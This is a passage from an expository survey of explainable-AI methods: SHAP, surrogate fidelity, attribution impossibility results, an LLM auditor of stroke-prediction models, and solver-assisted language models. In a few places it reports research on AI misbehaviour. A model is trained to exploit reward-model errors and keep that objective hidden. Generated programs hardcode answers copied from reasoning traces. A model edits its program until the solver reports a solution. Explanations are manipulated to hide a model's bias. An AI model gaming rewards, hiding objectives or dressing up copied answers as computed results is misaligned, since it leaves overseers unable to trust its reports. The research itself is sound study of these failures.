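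Suppose the lender's customers earn either 1,000 or 3,000 euros a month. Each month's income is 3,000 in nine cases out of ten, independently of the other month's. The output is 1 for "unstable" and 0 otherwise. Without any information, the average output is 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18. Knowing only that the applicant earned 3,000 last month changes it to 0.1, knowing only that she earned 1,000 this month changes it to 0.9, and knowing both makes it 1. The scores are

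Last month: ½(0.1 − 0.18) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.01

This month: ½(0.9 − 0.18) + ½(1 − 0.1) = 0.81

The scores and the starting average of 0.18 add up to the output of 1. If incomes of 1,000 and 3,000 were equally common, the starting average would be 0.5 and each month would score 0.25, even though only the other customers would differ, not the network or the applicant. The score of 0.01 doesn't mean that last month's income was irrelevant to the label, since the applicant would have avoided that label if she had earned 1,000 euros in both months. SHAP scores measure how far each feature moved the output from the average for the people chosen for comparison, but they don't show what the applicant would have to change.

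Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a feature that is absent from the input scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of the other features. The proof assumes a definition of a missing feature, and the calculation above shows how much the scores depend on that definition.

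The number of sets S doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 21 features, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of these sets. One such method, Kernel SHAP, runs LIME's loop but gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Many such methods treat features as independent, so they may fill in a missing age as 20 for someone who has been employed for 30 years.

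### Conditions that keep an output and changes that flip it

Anchors, a later method by LIME's designers, returns a condition instead of scores. The condition, called an anchor, is one that the input meets and under which the output is nearly always the same. The user sets what "nearly always" means, for example 95% of the sampled inputs that meet the condition. Of the lender's customers who earned 1,000 euros this month, 90% get the label "unstable". "Earned 1,000 euros this month" is therefore an anchor at a threshold of 90%, but at 95% the anchor has to include last month's income too. An abductive explanation, by contrast, allows no exceptions within its region.

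A counterfactual explanation is an input as close as possible to the original that receives a different output. The applicant would have avoided the label with 500 euros more this month or 500 euros less last month. The two changes are equally small, but she might consider the second absurd. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes how solvers can search for counterfactuals that are minimal, plausible and possible to act on.

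Anchors and counterfactuals, like TREPAN, LIME and SHAP, each answer part of the dependence question. An anchor gives conditions under which the output would probably stay the same, and a counterfactual gives one change that would alter it. None of these methods answers the justification question. Fitting a rule to a lender's refusals does not mean the lender has adopted it, so the lender cannot cite the rule as grounds for refusing a loan.

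### What agreement with the outputs leaves open

The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of a stated set of inputs on which the surrogate and the network agree. But a surrogate can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reason for the network's outputs. Suppose that in all 10,000 of a lender's files, the applicants with a permanent contract are exactly those with a company pension. The network labels everyone without a permanent contract "unstable" and ignores pensions. A surrogate with the rule "no pension, therefore unstable" has a fidelity of 100%, and so does one with the correct rule, so no test on these files can distinguish them.

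Querying the network about applicants outside the files can distinguish the two rules. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so if four fifths of real applicants have both a permanent contract and a pension, and the rest have neither, about 16% of the applicants it generates at first have a contract but no pension. The network does not label them "unstable", which refutes the rule about pensions. But if the law requires every permanent contract to include a pension, the two rules differ only about imaginary applicants unless the law changes. A network trained on these files could also just as well have used pensions, or a mixture of the two features, because nothing in the training data favoured one over the other.

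COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to its scores and, because the formula depended on race, accused COMPAS of depending on race too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear formula cannot reproduce a curve, so it may use race to make up some of the difference even if COMPAS does not use race. This objection does not affect ProPublica's other finding, that the errors in the scores differed between racial groups, which does not rely on a fitted formula.

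High average fidelity can also hide complete failure for a small group. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and a surrogate disagrees with the network about all of them but about nobody else. Its fidelity is 99%, but every explanation it gives a self-employed applicant is wrong. Or suppose the network labels only 1% of applicants "unstable". A surrogate that never uses that label can have a fidelity of 99% and explain none of the cases anyone is likely to ask about. Reporting fidelity separately for each group and each output would reveal both failures, but only if someone thought to check the groups affected.

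Researchers have many other ways to evaluate explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the measures from 362 publications on the subject into 41 groups. They note that there is usually no correct explanation to compare with, because finding one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. Human judgement is a poor substitute because a person who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong or the model behaves strangely.

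### Surrogates that agree on every input

For some networks, researchers can build a surrogate that always agrees with the network. For any fixed set of active max(0, z) units, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. An engineer can therefore rewrite the network as a decision tree whose tests determine which units are active and whose leaves contain the sums. With 20 units, the tree could have about a million leaves, although many may be unreachable. Vidal and Ferry list compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the tasks that researchers now give to solvers. They note that solvers for one common type of optimisation problem have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

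A tree fitted to the outputs of the lender's original network is very small. If this month's income t is greater than last month's income l, the tree computes the gap as t − l, and otherwise as l − t. It assigns the label if the gap is more than 1,500. The replacement network has identical outputs, so it gives the same tree. The tree therefore fully describes how each network's output depends on its inputs, but it cannot show how either network computes that output.

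A stricter test would compare the intermediate steps of a surrogate and a network as well as their outputs. Suppose a surrogate first calculates how much the applicant's income fell. An engineer could record that number for many applicants and look for a unit in the network with the same values. This test distinguishes the original network from the replacement, because only the original has such a unit. But if the engineer also accepts sums and differences of units, the replacement passes too, because its three units can be combined as max(0, t − l) − max(0, t) + max(0, l), which always equals the size of the fall. The result therefore depends on how freely the engineer may match steps to units.

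### Whether a surrogate has to be exact

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", where an explanation is a separate model meant to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, she argues, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If it does not, it is wrong about some inputs, and users generally cannot tell which. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so she thinks people have no basis for trusting either the surrogate or the model. She prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions".

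The argument is convincing for surrogates meant to stand in for the whole model. It does not show that every explanation must be wrong, because a partial statement can be true without reproducing the model. For example, an engineer may be able to prove that a certain field on the form never affects the label. The exact tree for the lender's network is also correct for every input, but it supports Rudin's practical advice, since the lender could use the tree instead of the network.

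Rudin recommends doing this from the start for important decisions. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Both examples use tables of meaningful features, whereas people usually add a neural component to a symbolic system because the input is an image or a text. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

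In *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher replies that methods like LIME work much as idealised models do in science. Scientists often learn from models they know to be partly false. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract one another, but it is still useful, partly because these details make little difference to an ordinary gas at moderate pressure. A surrogate would be an idealised model of another model, and could help people understand that model without matching its output on every input or using the same procedure.

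Some simplifications do cause harm, though, and Emily Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) gives the example of a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the simplification. The problem seems to be that the simplification distorted the comparison people wanted to make between roads and farms. Falsehood alone cannot be the problem, because the gas law also contains falsehoods.

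The same standard can be applied to surrogates. A tree that is wrong about every self-employed applicant may summarise well how a lender treats its customers in general, but it is a bad explanation to give to a self-employed applicant. A formula that uses race in place of criminal history may predict a program's scores well, but that does not show whether the program uses race. Physicists can measure real gases to find out where the gas law fails. Users of a surrogate need a similar way to find out where it fails, and average fidelity does not provide one. Sullivan thinks that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations are prone to failing as idealisations, and she suggests remedies.

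Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, agree that fidelity is not the measure of an idealisation's value. But they think black-box methods are best suited to showing what a model does, not how it does it. The idealisation reply can therefore defend surrogates as answers to the dependence question, but it leaves the mechanism question open.

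Oh and Jin also warn against treating an explanation of a model as an explanation of the world. A scientist may have a model that predicts accurately and a correct explanation of what the model relies on. Neither shows that the model reaches its predictions in the way nature produces the outcomes, and Oh and Jin argue that this would remain true even if both were perfect. To support a claim about nature, the scientist needs other evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory. Similarly, even if a surrogate correctly indicates that the lender's network relies on changes in income, that does not show that changes in income cause people to miss loan payments.

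## How explanations drawn from outputs hold up when tested

High fidelity does not show whether a surrogate or a list of feature scores gives readers true beliefs about the network. Researchers can test this by choosing a question whose answer they already know, such as whether a higher income would lower an applicant's risk score, and checking whether the explanation leads to the right answer. Some of the results are mathematical proofs, and others come from models in which researchers planted a flaw.

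### One score, two opposite answers

People usually consult feature scores to learn whether a model's output depends on a particular feature. A refused applicant may want to know whether earning more would help her, and an engineer may want to know whether a hospital's watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that scores from SHAP and similar methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

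The main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for an output add up to the difference between that output and the average output over a baseline of one or more chosen inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a line from a baseline input to the actual one.

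To see how the proof works, suppose two networks estimate an applicant's risk of missing payments from a single feature, this month's income, and the baseline is 3,000 euros.

| This month's income | Risk in network A | Risk in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 euros | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 euros (the applicant) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,200 euros | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3,000 euros (the baseline) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for both networks. But earning 200 euros more would raise the applicant's risk in network A and lower it in network B, so the score cannot help her decide what to do. The same reasoning works with more features, because some models depend on only one of them, and linearity then gives that feature the same score as before.

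The theorem assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the range the user is asking about, such as 3,000 euros when the range is 800 to 1,200. It also assumes that, for any given behavior inside that range, the class of possible models includes some that behave that way there and are piecewise linear outside it. Networks of moderate size built from max(0, z) units meet this second condition.

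Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and his co-authors say, users can do no better than random guessing. They mean this in a precise sense. Suppose a user has to decide between "more income raises the risk" and "more income lowers the risk". Specificity is the lowest probability that she accepts the first statement, taken over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the same for the second statement. The theorem is that, for any rule she applies to the scores,

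specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "raises" gives 1 + 0, so neither falls short of the best possible rule.

This result describes the worst case, so it does not mean that SHAP is wrong half the time about the networks people actually train, and someone who knows that her model is linear can rely on the scores completely. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature of an input by up to a tenth of its range in each direction and compared the change in the output with what a user would infer from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and the plain gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes at the input itself, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images every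 method was about as accurate as guessing, although those tests varied single pixels, which few users would care about.

The proposed remedy is to change the feature and see what happens. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and she knows the output never changes faster than the feature. By the paper's formula, about five random queries detect such an effect with over 90% probability. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, she needs roughly 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with each added feature. The theorem therefore limits what a list of scores can convey, but not necessarily what someone can learn from the outputs themselves if she can choose the inputs and has few enough features to test.

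*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions. If a model's features include even one correlated group, scores for individual features may be unable to represent a very simple function, whereas scores for whole groups can. One might want to score features together for a network like the lender's, which responds to the difference between two months' incomes.

### Flaws that nobody is looking for

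When LIME revealed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", the flaw was obvious. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also expose a flaw that the user does not suspect and might not recognise.

They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal in the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one case, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of these X-rays switched to "pre-puberty", and as clean only if fewer than 10% did.

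They then applied four methods that highlight influential pixels. On hand X-rays with the tag, they compared each method's map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means the maps are identical. The maps of flawed networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but the maps of clean networks, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag was therefore not reliable evidence that a network was using it. With the blurred background, all four methods did poorly at showing that a flawed network relied on the blur.

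An engineer who has never heard of the tag may look only at X-rays without it. Adebayo and his co-authors compared the maps of flawed and clean networks on such images and concluded that the maps do not reveal the flaw, but their figures are less clear. On hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers class as weak, so the maps of the two networks did differ. An engineer may not be able to use this difference, because she usually has one network and no clean copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also evaluates explanation methods where the signal is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective at detecting it.

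The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told half of the groups about possible false signals and left the others to find out for themselves. The table gives the median answers about a flawed network.

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
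| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but the only group that clearly rejected the flawed network had been warned and shown named concepts. Unwarned participants who saw influential training images gave both networks a 3, so their caution did not distinguish the flawed network from the clean one.

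Nobody tried to deceive the participants in this study, but someone might in practice. Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that these two methods can be made to give innocuous explanations for a biased model.

These experiments were part of the early work questioning post-hoc methods, and Adebayo and colleagues tested only image networks. Later researchers also planted flaws, but they changed who looked for them and which tools they used, and got quite different results.

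### When two explanations of one output disagree

A user who distrusts one explanation can get a second from another method, but the two may disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

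Krishna and his co-authors defined measures based on these complaints. Suppose one method ranks income, age and debt as the top three features, in that order, and another ranks income, debt and postcode. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3, but only income has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. The researchers applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs.

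Agreement between explanation methods varied widely. For a network trained on seven features from criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient, which both score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

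In a further study, the researchers showed data scientists and academics such conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) reply in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because they measure different things. Each method depends on a decision about what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, or which changed inputs count as nearby, and different decisions lead to different scores. For the lender's network, for example, a line fitted near the applicant's incomes gave the two months equal and opposite weights for the gap, while their SHAP scores for the label were 0.01 and 0.81. All four numbers were correct, because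 the line measures the effect of small changes and SHAP measures the distance from other customers.

So disagreement alone does not prove that any method is wrong. But on this view, "which features mattered most?" has no answer until somebody says what they mean by it. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten assumptions and settings that researchers should report with their scores. A user who gets a coloured chart from a software package probably didn't choose these and may not know that anyone did.

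Research from 2026 has found the same problem in other settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines how the scores from a single method change with the way it alters the image, using flood detection in radar images. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that one cannot call a model's explanations stable without naming the method that produced them.

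*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applies the same explanation method to different models. It reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no answers. In 35.4% of the pairs, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In the paper's example, a tree-based model and a linear model both rate a defendant as high-risk, but according to the scores, the main reason is his prior convictions for the first model and his age for the second. Rankings agreed far more often between two models of the same type than between a tree model and a linear one.

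SHAP scores depend only on a model's outputs, so models with identical outputs for all inputs get identical scores. The models in these comparisons agreed only on the final yes or no, so this point is different from the argument about networks with the same outputs and different computations. The models could still differ in confidence and in how they would treat people outside the data, and their SHAP scores reflected those differences. A bank that replaces its model with another that makes the same decisions may therefore owe its customers different explanations.

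### An auditor that can only ask for predictions

The best evidence that outputs can reveal a great deal comes from *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026). Liu and Yang had a language model skip the scores and query the prediction model directly, as Bilodeau and his co-authors had recommended.

They used records of about 19,000 stroke patients from an international drug trial of the 1990s. Each record has 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was drowsy. They trained four kinds of model, including a neural network, on the earlier patients to predict each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models, for 32 in total.

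The models' outputs are log-odds, a scale on which subtracting 1 turns a risk of 50% into one of about 27%. Liu and Yang planted flaws of three kinds:

- One flaw subtracted 1 from the log-odds of a subgroup, such as patients above a certain age with a certain deficit, so that the model underestimated their risk.
- Another reversed a known risk factor. If f(x) is the model's output for a patient and f(x_ref) its output for the same patient without the factor, the flawed model gives 2f(x_ref) − f(x). A factor that used to add 0.8 now takes away 0.8.
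- The third added or subtracted 1 above an arbitrary cut point, for instance in blood pressure.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could write code to send the model inputs for any patients it chose and get log-odds back, but it could not see the model's weights or the patient records. Its instructions were to explain the model and list its problems and any unexpected relationships, with no mention that anything had been planted. It audited each model three times, typically with about a dozen tool calls. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the replies beforehand, and a program applied them.

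GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on a given model always had the same result, so there are only 24 independent cases, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. It missed only the smallest of the reversals. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, it listed the planted flaw first.

The auditor also wrote surrogates made of weighted sums of inputs, thresholds and products of two inputs. On later patients, these reproduced an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds (mean R²), compared with 95.9% for surrogates that an analyst had fitted. But the auditor's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so although a program can check them, hardly anyone could understand one by reading it.

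Liu and Yang give two reasons for caution about the success rate. The instructions described the three kinds of problem to look for, so the test does not show whether the auditor would find other kinds of flaw. And a short program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, although its authors knew exactly what they had planted and gave it a list of known risk factors.

The auditor also reported far too many problems. Of its 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed the researchers' specified check, though they had expected at most 10% to fail. The researchers examined the failures afterwards and found that 412 described something real but smaller than the check required, and 79 described something true for at least 5% of patients. They could not find the problems described in the other 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, in the model. The auditor reported even more problems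 per run on clean models (17.3 on average) than on flawed ones (10.0). On flawed models, the first problem listed was nearly always the planted flaw, but on clean models the first problem passed the check in only 6 of 21 runs. Someone who does not know whether a model is flawed therefore has to check each report, which again takes only queries.

### What the audit establishes, and about which question

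Adebayo's participants mostly failed to reject flawed networks, while GPT-6 Astra found nearly every flaw. The comparison is unfair because GPT-6 Astra had named inputs, large flaws to find and a description of what counted as a problem. Still, the most important difference is probably that the participants looked at finished explanations, whereas GPT-6 Astra could test a hypothesis by changing an input. To check whether drowsiness had the wrong effect, it only had to compare predictions for drowsy and alert patients who were otherwise the same.

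That is a dependence question, like all the others in the audit. With 25 inputs there are only 300 pairs, so a systematic search can cover the main effects and most of the simple interactions. An image of 10,000 pixels has about 50 million pairs, and few pixels are meaningful on their own. The planted subgroups were also fairly large, each containing 6% to 13% of the training patients. The audit is good evidence that queries can answer the dependence question for small models with meaningful inputs, but it gives little reason to expect the same for a network that takes scans as input.

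It provides no evidence either way on the mechanism question. Liu and Yang added each flaw to the output after the model had finished computing, so the flaw was not in any of the network's units or weights. An auditor could describe the flaw perfectly without learning anything about how the network works. For instance, the lender's two networks would have received identical audits.

In six further runs, the auditor could also inspect the weights of the two clean neural networks. Its surrogates then reached a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 when it could only query the same networks. Such a small difference is expected when the task is to reproduce outputs, because an auditor that can get the output for any input does not need the weights. The runs did not test whether weights help in finding out how a network computes its outputs.

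An auditing game that Liu and Yang count among the forerunners of their work gave a different result. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and it learned to exploit their errors. Four teams who did not know about this objective then looked for worrying behaviour in the model and its cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

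The two results are compatible, because a person can systematically vary 25 clinical inputs but not all the messages one might send to a chatbot. The teams also had a harder question. They had to find the common cause of the odd answers they noticed, and this involves the question of origin as well as dependence. It is hard to say how much the weights contributed, because the three successful teams also had the training data, and their methods included searching it, examining the model's internals and testing its behaviour. Only one team worked under the restricted condition, so its failure could also have been partly bad luck.

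### From the model to the world

Even a perfect audit would describe only the model. Doctors and scientists often want more, because a model trained on thousands of patients may have picked up something true that nobody knew. Oh and Jin warn that even a correct explanation of an accurate model does not establish how nature works. They allow that it can suggest how nature might work, if other evidence makes the suggestion worth pursuing.

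Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured a related gap between how well a surrogate model fits a network and how well it fits the data. He trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. That was less than the 87% accounted for by the network, and also less than the 78% accounted for by a linear model fitted directly to the costs.

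The size of that drop is puzzling. If all four figures describe the same people and the surrogate is the best linear fit to the network, then most of the network's remaining error must be linear, and a simple correction would raise the network to about 98%. Training should have removed such an error, so the exact figures may partly reflect how the models were fitted or evaluated.

A second experiment by Eshbaugh, on California house prices, supports the point without relying on that comparison. He trained a network on middle-income districts and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in those districts and in the richest tenth, which the network had not seen in training. But the surrogate went from clearly worse than the network in the middle-income districts, with a typical error of 0.72 compared with 0.52, to slightly better in the richest districts,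 with 0.84 compared with 0.93.

The stroke models allow a direct test of whether reading a model faithfully reveals anything about patients. From the clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that were not established medical knowledge. Liu and Yang checked which held, in the stated direction, among patients who joined the trial later. For comparison, they used random pairs of inputs and a conventional statistical scan of the training data, which produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates. They also repeated the comparison after dropping every relationship that did not hold in the training data.

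| Source of the relationships | Held in later patients | Held, after a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Statistical scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

Most of the relationships the auditor extracted from the models failed when tested, even though its surrogates matched the models closely. The models had learned a good deal of noise, so an accurate description of them included that noise. Of the 19 distinct relationships that passed both checks, the scan had found 16 without using any of the audited models. A relationship counted as holding if it merely helped predict the outcome after the other inputs were taken into account, so even these 19 may not be causes of death or disability.

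## Language models that use a solver or write out their reasoning

Surrogates, feature scores and audits describe a model from outside, but a language model can also write its own account before it answers. It may write a program for a solver to run, or reason in ordinary sentences, which researchers call a chain of thought. Both produce a series of steps that end in the answer, but those steps may not be why the model gave that answer.

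### What the solver guarantees

*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that combines a language model with a solver. The language model translates a problem into a formal language, following a description of the grammar and a few worked examples. For instance, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue_book > yellow_book, where each variable is a position from 1 to 5. A solver suited to the type of problem then works out the answer, and fixed rules or a language model turn the result back into a sentence.

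*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which Lyu and colleagues published the same year, takes a similar approach. The model writes a reasoning chain that mixes plain-language sub-questions with code, and an interpreter or solver runs the code to get the answer.

In these systems, "faithful" means only that the solver's derivation correctly shows how the language model's program led to the answer. The program takes the place of the symbols that a network passes to a downstream reasoner. An ordinary chain of thought is not guaranteed to be faithful even in this sense, because a model can write out one calculation and then give an answer that does not follow from it.

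Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". But y follows from the formulation p even if p is wrong; p has to be correct only for y to answer the original problem. As with other derivations, neither guarantee explains why the network wrote p.

### A valid derivation from an incomplete program

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small seating puzzle that can be restated as a schedule. Ann, Bob and Cy will each give a talk, at 9, 10 or 11 o'clock. Ann must speak before Bob, and Cy cannot speak at 9. The question is whether Ann has to speak at 9.

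She does. If she spoke at 11, there would be no later slot for Bob. If she spoke at 10, Bob would have to speak at 11, which would leave Cy with 9. A correct program for the solver contains these lines:

a, b, c ∈ {9, 10, 11}, all different

a < b

c ≠ 9

To find out whether Ann has to speak at 9, the program adds the constraint a ≠ 9 and checks whether any schedule is still possible. None is, so she has to speak at 9.

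Now suppose the language model leaves out c ≠ 9. The solver finds a schedule with Cy at 9, Ann at 10 and Bob at 11, so the answer is no. This schedule satisfies every line of the program, and the derivation correctly shows how the solver found it. But the answer is wrong because the model omitted a constraint, and the derivation cannot include a constraint that is not in the program. The solver's log would be the same whether the model missed the sentence about Cy or treated it as irrelevant to a question about Ann.

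If the model omits a constraint and the solver finds no schedule, that result still holds for the full puzzle, because adding a constraint can only rule schedules out. But a schedule that the solver does find may break the missing constraint. If the model instead invents a constraint, any schedule the solver finds is valid, but a result that none exists may be wrong.

Translation fails more often on some types of problem than on others. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, had Gemma 4, an open language model, translate 77 problems from seven domains. In six of the domains, including seating and timetabling, every translation led to a valid solution or a correct report that there was none. No translation did so in the seventh, duty scheduling, where the model has to express totals, such as how many workers are needed each day and how many shifts each worker may take.

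Logic-LM has the language model revise its program when the solver returns an error message, but a program with a missing constraint usually runs without errors. Sarkar's system also handles programs that have no solution. It sends the model a minimal set of the program's constraints that contradict one another, which it finds much as solvers find abductive explanations. For one roster, the set contained the staffing requirement for the last day and the limits for all six workers. The model had made the staffing requirement stricter than the text did, and after it relaxed the requirement, the next run produced a valid roster. With this kind of feedback, the system solved a third of the scheduling problems correctly. A missing constraint creates no contradiction, so the method cannot detect it.

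Less informative feedback can lead a model to invent more solutions. When a weaker model received only the solver's raw messages, it invented solutions to 79% of the problems that had none, compared with 7% when it received the conflicting constraints. Sarkar explains that such a model tends to keep editing its program until the solver finds a solution. The final derivation is then valid, but for a different problem from the one posed.

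In 2023, Logic-LM scored on average 18.4% higher than chain-of-thought reasoning on five sets of logic problems. Sarkar found no such advantage. Gemma 4 was right on 98.7% of the problems when it reasoned in prose, and on 89.6% when it used the solver with the best feedback. Sarkar therefore thinks the solver is mainly valuable for its certificates, which let others check that a solution is optimal or that none exists.

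### Answers that come before the program

Many language models now write a long passage of reasoning, called a trace, before they write the program. Amonkar and colleagues examined whether the models were already solving the problem in the trace. They looked for what they call solver-like behavior, which is text that assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns, such as "if Ann speaks at 10, then Bob must speak at 11".

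The study collected 2,000 traces and programs from three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The problems involved calendars, itineraries for meeting friends, logic grids and stacks of blocks. The models were instructed to leave the solving to the program. Even so, 85% of the traces contained solver-like behavior, which took up 24% of all the text in the traces. Depending on the model, 86% to 96% of the traces with this behavior reached a complete answer.

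The researchers then compared each program with its trace to see whether the program computed the answer or copied it from the trace. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) had copied some or all of the trace's answer. The table shows what each kind of program might do if asked to schedule the three talks, and how often the programs were right when the trace's answer was wrong.

| Kind of program | Example | Number | Right when the trace was wrong |
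|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints "Ann 9, Bob 10, Cy 11" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | Sets Ann to 9, then searches for the others | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Searches, but tries the trace's schedule first | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Searches under all the constraints | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

A hardcoded program supports its answer no better than the prose reasoning did, but people cannot tell this from the output alone. When the trace's answer was correct, all 26 hardcoded programs that could be compared passed the correctness test. Hardcoding was very uneven, since GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of the 47 programs for a single type of problem, planning meetings in Python.

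Most programs computed their answers, so their derivations correctly describe where those answers came from. But 37 of the 84 independent programs in the table printed the same wrong answer as the trace. The model may have misread a constraint once and used the misreading in both the program and the trace. Another language model classified the programs and may have missed some subtler copying. Its classifications agreed with a human check on 38 of 40 programs, but the person checking had seen the classifier's evidence.

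Warning models not to solve the problem in their reasoning traces reduced solver-like behavior by only about a quarter. The warnings nearly eliminated hardcoded itineraries from GPT-OSS-120B's programs, but some programs still followed an order of meetings that the model had chosen in its trace. It was more effective to replace names, times and places with placeholders and supply the real values only when the program ran. On the two types of problem where the researchers tried this, it reduced solver-like text by 97% with no loss of accuracy. Because the model never sees the values, it cannot copy an answer from its trace, so the derivation shows how the values led to the answer.

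### From the verdict to the reply

In the puzzle about the talks, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for the correct program, but the reply to the user should be "yes, Ann has to speak at 9". In many systems, a language model converts the solver's result into the reply. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that a certificate applies to the solver's result, not to the sentence the user reads.

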